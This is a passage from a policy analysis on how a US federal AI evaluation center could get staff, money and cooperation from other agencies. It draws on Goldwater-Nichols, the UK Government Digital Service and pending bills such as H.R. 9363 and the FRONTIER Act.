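Good evidence suggests that better officers took the posts. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the Gulf War of 1991, said the act had dramatically improved the quality of people sent to his headquarters. James Locher's *Has It Worked?* (2001) collects similar testimony from other commanders. Locher ran the 1985 Senate study and helped to write the act, so he isn't a neutral judge, but promotion figures and later audits broadly support him on this point. Joint Staff officers had worse promotion prospects than their colleagues before the act, and equal or better ones after it.

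The services also spent years looking for ways around the rule, which suggests that it constrained them. Fifteen years after the act was passed, it had changed normal practice but had not ended the exceptions. GAO's *Joint Officer Development Has Improved, but a Strategic Approach Is Needed* (2002) found that a quarter of new generals and admirals in fiscal 2001 still needed a waiver because they lacked the required joint experience. More than a third of the most important joint posts had no officer with the full joint qualification.

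The rule also had drawbacks. Three years on a joint staff left an officer less time to command a ship or a battalion, and some officers took the posts mainly to meet the requirement. In 2007 the Pentagon began to let officers earn joint credit through shorter assignments, and Congress later cut the minimum posting to two years.

Evidence about results in war is weaker. In 1980 a mission to rescue American hostages in Iran failed. Its helicopters, planes and troops came from different services and had trained largely apart. During the invasion of Grenada in 1983, some units couldn't talk to each other by radio. Operations in Panama in 1989 and the Gulf in 1991 went much better. But the same act had also given regional commanders clear authority over all the forces in their area, and by 1991 the services had better weapons, more training and several years of higher budgets behind them. Iraq's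 army was also much weaker. Cooperation still broke down in Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan in 2002, when air commanders learned of the plan late and ground troops struggled to get air support.

### Approving other departments' technology

The Government Digital Service (GDS) had the most immediate power of the four. Francis Maude, a Conservative minister, set it up in the Cabinet Office in 2011, and Mike Bracken, who had run digital development at the Guardian newspaper, led it. British departments had spent years buying very large computer systems from a few suppliers, and the systems were often late and over budget. Maude made departments get the Cabinet Office's approval for technology spending above a limit, which for much of the period was £5 million for most technology and £100,000 for a public digital service.

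The Treasury made this approval a condition of departments' authority to spend. An official who signed a contract without it might have to explain irregular spending to Parliament, so a refusal from GDS had consequences that a refusal from the American drug office did not have. GDS specialists asked whether the department could reuse an existing system, split the contract or buy something cheaper, and then approved the project, attached conditions or turned it down.

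The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2017) reports GDS's estimate that its controls saved about £1.3 billion in the five years to April 2016. That figure may overstate the controls' effect. GDS compared what departments finally spent with what they had proposed, and a department that expects its proposal to be cut back has a reason to propose too much. Departments were also facing severe budget cuts and might have dropped some projects anyway. But some of the saving must be real, because GDS could stop departments from signing particular contracts.

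GDS was better at stopping projects than at improving them. The National Audit Office's early review of a system for paying farm subsidies found in 2015 that costs had risen from £155 million to £215 million, and that farmers had to go back to paper forms after the online application failed. GDS had pressed for an unusual design with many small components, and the farm payments agency lacked the skills to join them together. The parliamentary committee that examined the project harshly criticised the fighting between its senior officials. A coordinator with a veto can impose its technical opinions on people who know more about the work, and it doesn't have to deal with the users when the system fails.

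Departments could also decline to use what GDS built. Its identity service, Verify, was supposed to let people prove who they were to any part of government. The tax authority kept its own system and developed it further, and GDS's power to reject contracts gave it no way to make the tax authority want Verify. By February 2019, 3.6 million people had signed up to Verify, against a target of 25 million by 2020, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify*.

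Maude left the Cabinet Office in 2015. Bracken resigned within months, and several of his senior colleagues followed. The spending controls stayed, but the auditors found in 2017 that GDS had struggled to redefine its role as departments built their own digital teams. In 2021 the government moved the controls and digital strategy to a separate office, which it merged back into GDS in 2025. The government's *State of digital government review* (2025) described a fragmented system in which departments had little reason to share services, and estimated that 28% of central government's systems were outdated, slightly more than the year before.

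Of the four cases, this one comes closest to showing what happens when a coordinator keeps its formal powers but loses the minister who backed it. The approval rules stayed in place after Maude left, but GDS's influence declined. Part of the decline may reflect success, since departments with good digital staff need less supervision. But people who had obeyed GDS because Maude would telephone their minister evidently found it easier to argue with GDS after he left.

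### How much credit the powers deserve

Each of these powers came alongside other conditions that could have produced some cooperation without any new law, as happened with the year-2000 repairs. The intelligence reform followed the September 11 attacks and came with years of rising budgets. Goldwater-Nichols followed military failures and gave commanders new authority as well as changing promotions. GDS had a determined minister and a government desperate to save money.

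This problem affects the drug-budget disputes of 1997 least. There was no new crisis that autumn, the law was nine years old, and several agencies went through the same process under the same president. SAMHSA changed its request within weeks of the draft refusal, while the Pentagon held out longer and gave way after an appeal to the president. These disputes show that a budget threat can change an agency's behaviour, though two cases in one year can't establish a general rule. They also show that little of the change may survive the rest of the budget process.

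The surviving records overrepresent both failures and favorable accounts of reforms. Commissions and auditors investigate after something has gone wrong, so the missed clues before the Detroit plot are well documented, while a successful exchange of information between two analysts usually isn't. SAMHSA's retreat would probably be unknown if GAO had not chosen the agency as one of four to study in detail. But the people who designed a reform also write many of its histories, and offices tend to describe their unused powers as valuable leverage. No one has compared a large set of coordinators with and without such powers, and doing so would be difficult because governments grant these powers rarely and for many different reasons.

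Of the powers in these cases, the promotion rule has the strongest evidence. Promotion figures showed its effect on who took joint posts, and it lasted through several presidents and defense secretaries. The services sought waivers, which shows that they could not ignore it. Promotion boards had to apply the rule every year, so nobody had to argue for it again. Approval of spending, which ranks second, acted faster and could stop a bad purchase, but its influence faded with its sponsor, and it couldn't create cooperation. Certification produced one or two clear concessions. The power to transfer money has the weakest record, because the drug office had never used it by 1999 and the intelligence director can move only a small share without consent.

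The promotion rule would be hard to copy for AI testing. It took years to work, and it depended on a single employer controlling a rank that its staff badly wanted. Many of the scientists who understand nuclear weapons best work for contractors that run the Energy Department's laboratories, so the government doesn't decide their promotions. A machine-learning researcher who dislikes a compulsory posting can leave for an AI developer and earn several times as much. The rule could more easily apply to career staff at the NSA or in the Defense Department, where a year of testing frontier models could count towards a senior post.

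## What would the current proposals change?

No current American proposal would let a central evaluation body control another agency's budget or staff. Several would give it more money or let it pay experts more. H.R. 9363, which has advanced furthest in Congress, would write the US center into law but leave most of its staffing decisions to the Commerce Secretary. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

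The table measures each one against the six powers, with the two external powers in the last column.

| Proposal | Who appoints the head | Who hires and sets pay | Money | Power over other agencies' money or staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, with up to 15 experts on as much as $292,300 | $20 million a year authorized | None |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary, with no limit on the number of experts | $100 million a year authorized, plus fees | None |
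| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Ordinary rules | Registration fees | None |
| Larger center | The administration | The administration, for 80 to 150 technical staff | $67 million to $155 million a year proposed | None, but the director advises the president |
| National AI laboratory | A contractor | The contractor | A contract with Commerce | None |
| Move to the Energy Department | Probably the energy secretary | The Energy Department | A share of that department's budget | None outside the department |
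| Evaluators chosen by developers | The evaluator's owners | The evaluator | Developers' payments | None |

The Federation of American Scientists designed both the larger center and the laboratory. The FRONTIER Act would also create regulatory power over developers, but that wouldn't help a center borrow specialists such as chemists from other agencies.

### What H.R. 9363 would do

Jay Obernolte introduced the bill in June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved an amended version that summer by 29 votes to none. The committee worked from its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June. The amendment would require the Commerce Secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, which would be a new name for the existing center.

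The bill would give the center a legal basis, so an administration could no longer rename or abolish it without Congress. An administration could still leave it nearly empty, because the bill sets no minimum number of staff. The Secretary would have three months to appoint a director with suitable experience. The bill gives the director no fixed term and doesn't limit dismissal, so the White House could remove the next director after four days, as it did with Collin Burns.

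The Secretary would also appoint the staff, so a director who found a good evaluator would have to persuade the department to make the offer. The Secretary could hire up to 15 scientists, engineers and other professionals without following the usual laws on hiring and pay. Their pay could not exceed the vice president's official salary (3 U.S.C. 104), which is $292,300 in 2026.

That is about $39,000 more than the standard maximum for critical pay, but well below the $400,000 that Commerce can already request from the Office of Personnel Management. It would close about 12% of the gap for the senior evaluator with a $986,000 industry offer. The bill's main advantage over critical pay is that the department would not need outside approval, and the text includes no annual review at which an evaluator could lose the salary.

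Fifteen experts would be too few to staff a full testing programme. The Federation of American Scientists wants 80 to 150 technical staff, and UK AISI has more than 100. A team of 15 would have only three people each for cyber attack, biology, chemistry, nuclear weapons and loss of control. But the limit of 15 applies only to the special salaries, so the Secretary could hire others at ordinary rates.

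A budget of $20 million a year would limit the center at least as much as the cap would. If each employee cost about $642,000 including contracts and equipment, as in NIST's 2027 request, that budget would support 31 people, and about half of them (15) could be on special pay. If all 15 earned the maximum, their salaries and benefits would cost about $6 million a year.

### Whom the center must consult, and who must listen

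The bill requires the center's director to consult the secretaries of energy, defense and homeland security, the president's science adviser and the intelligence agencies. This duty applies only to the director, so an agency asked for two weapons scientists doesn't have to lend them or even reply.

A separate clause could help more, because under it the director "shall be included" in any interagency process on AI policy that the president's office convenes, and may send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office. Had this been law in spring 2026, Chris Fall would have had a good claim to join the formal discussions about Mythos, and Commerce officials could not have insisted that his findings go through them first.

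A president can still avoid the clause by deciding over the telephone with a few people he trusts. The clause also doesn't clearly cover the NSA director's judgement about which models cross the cyber threshold, because the NSA makes that decision itself. But an excluded director could at least tell Congress that the White House had broken the law, which would be awkward for the officials responsible. This clause is the closest the bill comes to the legal duty to listen discussed earlier, but it doesn't require anybody to answer the findings.

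Another clause might keep the findings out of government decisions. Information that a developer gives the center would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and no government could use it "to regulate an activity" of that developer related to the information. This is presumably meant to encourage developers to volunteer their models. But suppose the center tests an unreleased model and finds that it can plan an attack on a power grid. The developer could argue that the Commerce Department may not use the finding to justify export controls, because it rests on a model supplied in confidence. The text doesn't say whether a test result counts as information the developer provided, so a court might have to decide.

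The director "may" publish an evaluation but would not have to. Publication would be subject to NIST's ordinary review and to the developer's consent to the release of its information. This would give the director a legal power to publish, which the center now lacks, and would make an order to stop publishing harder to defend. But a Secretary who wanted the reports kept private could dismiss the director.

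The bill gives the director no power to make or enforce rules, and its provisions expire five years after enactment. It allows staff exchanges with similar bodies abroad, so a British tester could spend a year at the center. Such exchanges may be a cheap way for an office with few vacancies to gain experience.

### More duties and the same money

The committee's amendments gave the center more work without adding money or special posts. The new tasks cover standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their answers, and assessment of trends in AI systems that carry out AI research on their own.

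Obernolte had proposed one amendment to raise the authorization to $100 million a year and another to let the center hire as many technical experts as it needed. He withdrew the second for much the same reason as the first, conceding that the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call. The two changes made sense together because, at NIST's cost per employee, $100 million would support about 156 people, and a limit of 15 special salaries would cover fewer than one in ten of them.

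Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, withdrew a third amendment, on funding and loan repayment. It probably concerned the center's $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the center would otherwise have to repay from a budget not much larger than the loan.

Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a figure above $20 million, but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill". He didn't explain how a higher figure would do that. House Republican leaders have generally expected bills that authorize new spending to reduce another authorization by the same amount, so an extra $80 million a year might have kept the bill from reaching the House floor until its sponsors found a matching cut.

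The $20 million authorization could limit the center's funding as well as support it. House rules let any member object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorized amount, though the House often waives this rule. The president has requested $27 million for 2027, so a bill meant to strengthen the center could give its opponents a procedural argument for providing $7 million less than he requested.

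Supporters can reply that a modest bill with unanimous support is more useful than a generous one that fails, and that Congress can raise the sum later. This is a reasonable defense of the funding level, but a weaker defense of the director's lack of control over hiring. Fixing that would cost nothing, and none of the listed amendments tried to.

### The larger draft behind the bill

H.R. 9363 is a reduced version of one part of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft is 269 pages long and would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The sponsors therefore split most of it into 11 bills and put the rules for the most powerful models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

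The center lost a lot in the split. The draft would authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, and any money Congress appropriated would stay available until spent. It would let the Commerce Secretary appoint any number of experts at salaries up to the same $292,300. It would also remove the limit of 15 on a similar hiring power that NIST already has. H.R. 9363 presumably took its number from that limit.

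The draft establishes the center in the Commerce Department without placing it in NIST. NIST's director would then no longer have to divide money between the center and his other laboratories. The center's director would probably be closer to the Secretary, although the Secretary would still appoint the staff.

Fees are the most important difference. The center's director could charge large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) and spend the money without a further appropriation. The center could then keep testing models even if Congress refused to fund it in a given year. The fees could not exceed the center's costs, and the director would have to set them by regulation after public comment. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) would normally review that regulation and decide when to release the money, so the White House would keep some control.

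Developers would owe the fee whether or not they volunteered a model for testing, so it would not penalize those that cooperate. This proposal comes closest of any to giving an evaluation body its own budget.

In return, the center would have to do much more. The draft lists 27 duties, including detecting synthetic images, finding ways to use AI against fraud, and listing occupations that need AI training. The center would also license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that check whether developers manage catastrophic risks adequately. Large developers would have to hire an IVO and give it unredacted records. The center's director could demand extra audits, suspend an IVO's licence and refer cases to the attorney general, who could seek up to $1 million a day for each violation.

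The center would therefore become a regulator as well as a tester. Developers might be less open with evaluators whose colleagues could refer them for a fine. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a director with these powers would also be less likely to have legal protection from dismissal. The draft partly addresses the concern about openness by having private organisations do most of the auditing and by restricting how governments can use what developers hand over.

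One safety group also criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Saxena found that, of the draft's provisions, a three-year ban on state laws regulating how developers build models drew the most opposition.

The center's own provisions would also expire after three years. Developers would not need their first audit until a year after enactment, so Congress would have at most two years of results when deciding whether to renew the system. Experts might reasonably hesitate to leave permanent jobs for positions at the center that could end after three years.

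### A new office in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July with Trahan and four other members. The bill would move the licensing of IVOs to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans, IVOs and which model changes require new checks.

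The bill sets duties by company size. Developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would have to register with the under secretary and undergo an annual audit. Only those with at least $10 billion of spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to retain an IVO.

For a government tester, its best feature is a formal decision in which evidence matters. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only on a fresh finding. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order in writing and justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. That would be hard without technical evidence, which staff at the US center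 could provide. The officials who restricted Mythos and Fable faced no comparable requirement to explain their decisions.

But the bill doesn't mention the center, and it barely provides for the office it creates. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions establishes the under secretary. The bill authorizes no appropriation and grants no special hiring authority, and its fees cover little beyond registration. According to the post, such an office is unlikely to be able to write three sets of rules in 180 days. It would have to compete for the same few specialists with the center, which is in the same department.

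According to the post, the sponsors could still add money and staff, and it is odd for the Secretary, rather than the president, to appoint an under secretary. Appointment by the Secretary may have a legal advantage, because Congress has more room to protect officials from dismissal when department heads appoint them than when the president does. But the sponsors' summary mentions no such protection, and it would be hard to defend in court for an official who makes binding rules.

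### The rest of this Congress

By 17 September none of the package's bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte told Saxena that Congress could combine them for a vote in December. In late November he still hoped to pass the AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.

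The elections have changed what the two sponsors want. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats in January, so Trahan has less reason to accept Republican terms. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one, and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The roundup's account of the changes doesn't mention funding or staff for the new office.

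H.R. 9363 may be more likely to survive the change of majority because Democrats on the committee voted for it unanimously. Democrats could also use the delay to restore the $100 million.

### A larger center that advises the president

The larger of the Federation of American Scientists' two designs would keep the work inside the government and give it enough staff. The center's director would advise the president directly, much as Jade Leung advised the British prime minister while she worked at UK AISI. This would strengthen the center's position with other agencies even if it had no power over their budgets, because a defence laboratory, for example, is more likely to respond to someone who speaks directly to the president.

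However, Congress can't make a president meet an adviser or believe the advice, and a director who wants to keep access to the president has a reason to soften bad news. Even with a sympathetic president, the director would have a heavy workload, advising the president while managing well over 100 people and several classified projects.

Defenders of this design could reply that its two halves, testing and advice, can work separately. If the president lost interest, the center would still have its testers, secure computers and relationships with developers. Congress could reduce the pressure on the director by requiring written advice on major models, with a copy to the committees that oversee the center. A deputy could run the laboratory while the director was at the White House.

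A center with 150 technical staff would need fewer secondees, but it would probably recruit some of its specialists from the agencies whose help it still needed. It would also compete more with the NSA. The design therefore reduces the center's need for external powers in some subjects but could make cooperation harder in others.

### A national AI laboratory

The federation's other design would have Commerce sponsor a research laboratory run by a contractor. This design would allow more freedom over staff than any other proposal. The contractor would choose the director and could hire and pay staff outside the civil-service rules. The director would be a private employee, so the Supreme Court's rulings on dismissing officials would not apply directly.

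The laboratory could also get help from other agencies by doing paid work for them, which federal laboratories of this type can usually do if their sponsor agrees. For example, the Energy Department might pay for a test of models' knowledge of nuclear materials and send two specialists to help design it. Agencies often cooperate more readily on projects they pay for than on those they are asked to support, but the laboratory would then tend to study what its customers wanted to know.

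The main objection is that the contractor would have these freedoms but the government would still control the funding. Commerce would decide how much work to order each year and could end the contract, as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended the Institute for Defense Analyses' support for the weapons testers. The sponsor also usually controls what such a laboratory may publish, so an administration could use the agreement to keep findings from being published.

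A long agreement would help. Sponsors normally sign for up to five years and review the laboratory before they renew. A five-year contract would outlast many directors of the US center, and it could require publication of summaries by a fixed date. The government would still need its own experts, because a contractor can't make decisions that the law reserves to officials, such as whether to restrict a model.

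The laboratory would take about 18 months to set up. Developers release major models every few months, so the center would have to keep testing during that time, probably while losing some of its staff to the laboratory, which would pay more.

### Moving the center to another department

Moving the center to the Energy Department would put its testers under the same secretary as an important partner, the laboratories that design nuclear weapons and own some of the government's fastest classified computers. The energy secretary could settle a dispute between the testers and a laboratory manager, which the commerce secretary can't do.

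In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would create an evaluation programme in that department and require developers to take part. A developer that released an advanced model without complying would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill would give the testers a legal right to access models, which moving the evaluation body to another department would not do by itself.

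But the cyber experts would still work at the NSA, and many of the biologists at the National Institutes of Health and in the Defense Department. The center would gain one partner, but it would still coordinate the others without any power over them. It would also lose its daily contact with NIST's measurement scientists, and its agreements with developers might have to be signed again. Even a $100 million program could get little attention in a department that spends tens of billions of dollars a year, largely on nuclear weapons and cleaning up old weapons sites.

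Supporters of a move from Commerce to Energy can answer that NIST's scientists are easier to borrow than cleared weapons experts, because the scientists' work is mostly public. They can also point to UK AISI, which kept its influence after it changed departments in July 2026. But that change brought UK AISI closer to the head of government, which a move to Energy would not do for the US body.

The other places to put the body have clearer drawbacks. The Defense Department can hire experts more easily than Commerce and already contains the NSA, but it would probably keep more of the results secret, and universities and foreign partners might be less willing to work with it. Homeland Security has CISA's contacts with power companies and hospitals, but few specialists in nuclear weapons. An independent agency would avoid the internal politics of a department, but it would have no cabinet secretary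 to defend its budget, and *Slaughter* would make its leaders hard to protect from being fired by the president.

H.R. 9363 would allow, but not require, the Commerce Secretary to study whether the center should move to another part of Commerce or become a separate agency within the department. The clause doesn't cover moves to other departments.

### Evaluators that developers choose

The September accord relies on auditors that developers choose and pay, and the FRONTIER Act would add a government licence to a similar arrangement. Fathom, an organisation that promotes this model, argues that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules and that competing private verifiers could keep improving their methods. Private organisations can also pay market salaries and start work without waiting for an appropriation. If developers pay for the testing, a small government office could oversee far more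 of it than it could afford to do itself.

The weakness is that a developer can switch to a more lenient evaluator. Only a handful of companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, so losing one client might cost an IVO a large part of its income. Under the September accord, no public authority licenses the auditors.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this in several ways. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and declare where its money comes from. It must send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't ask for changes to the final version first. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.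 The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the IVOs were still independent.

Even so, the developer would choose which IVO to hire, and an experiment in India suggests this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, studied 473 factories in Gujarat that normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories polluted less.

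Congress could copy most of this design. The under secretary could assign a licensed IVO to each developer and pay the IVO from a fee charged to all developers. The repeat checks would be harder to copy. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney, but two competent teams can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at breaking its safeguards.

That makes skilled government testers more important under this system. Before licensing an IVO, the under secretary would have to find every part of its plan adequate to ensure that the models it assessed had acceptable protection against catastrophe. An office without biologists or security researchers could check that the plan was complete, but it could not easily tell whether a proposed test would detect a model giving dangerous help with a pathogen. Many private evaluators would also lack the clearance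 to learn what a dangerous answer looks like. The US center could supply both the technical expertise and the classified knowledge if the bill gave it a role and the agencies agreed to lend their experts.
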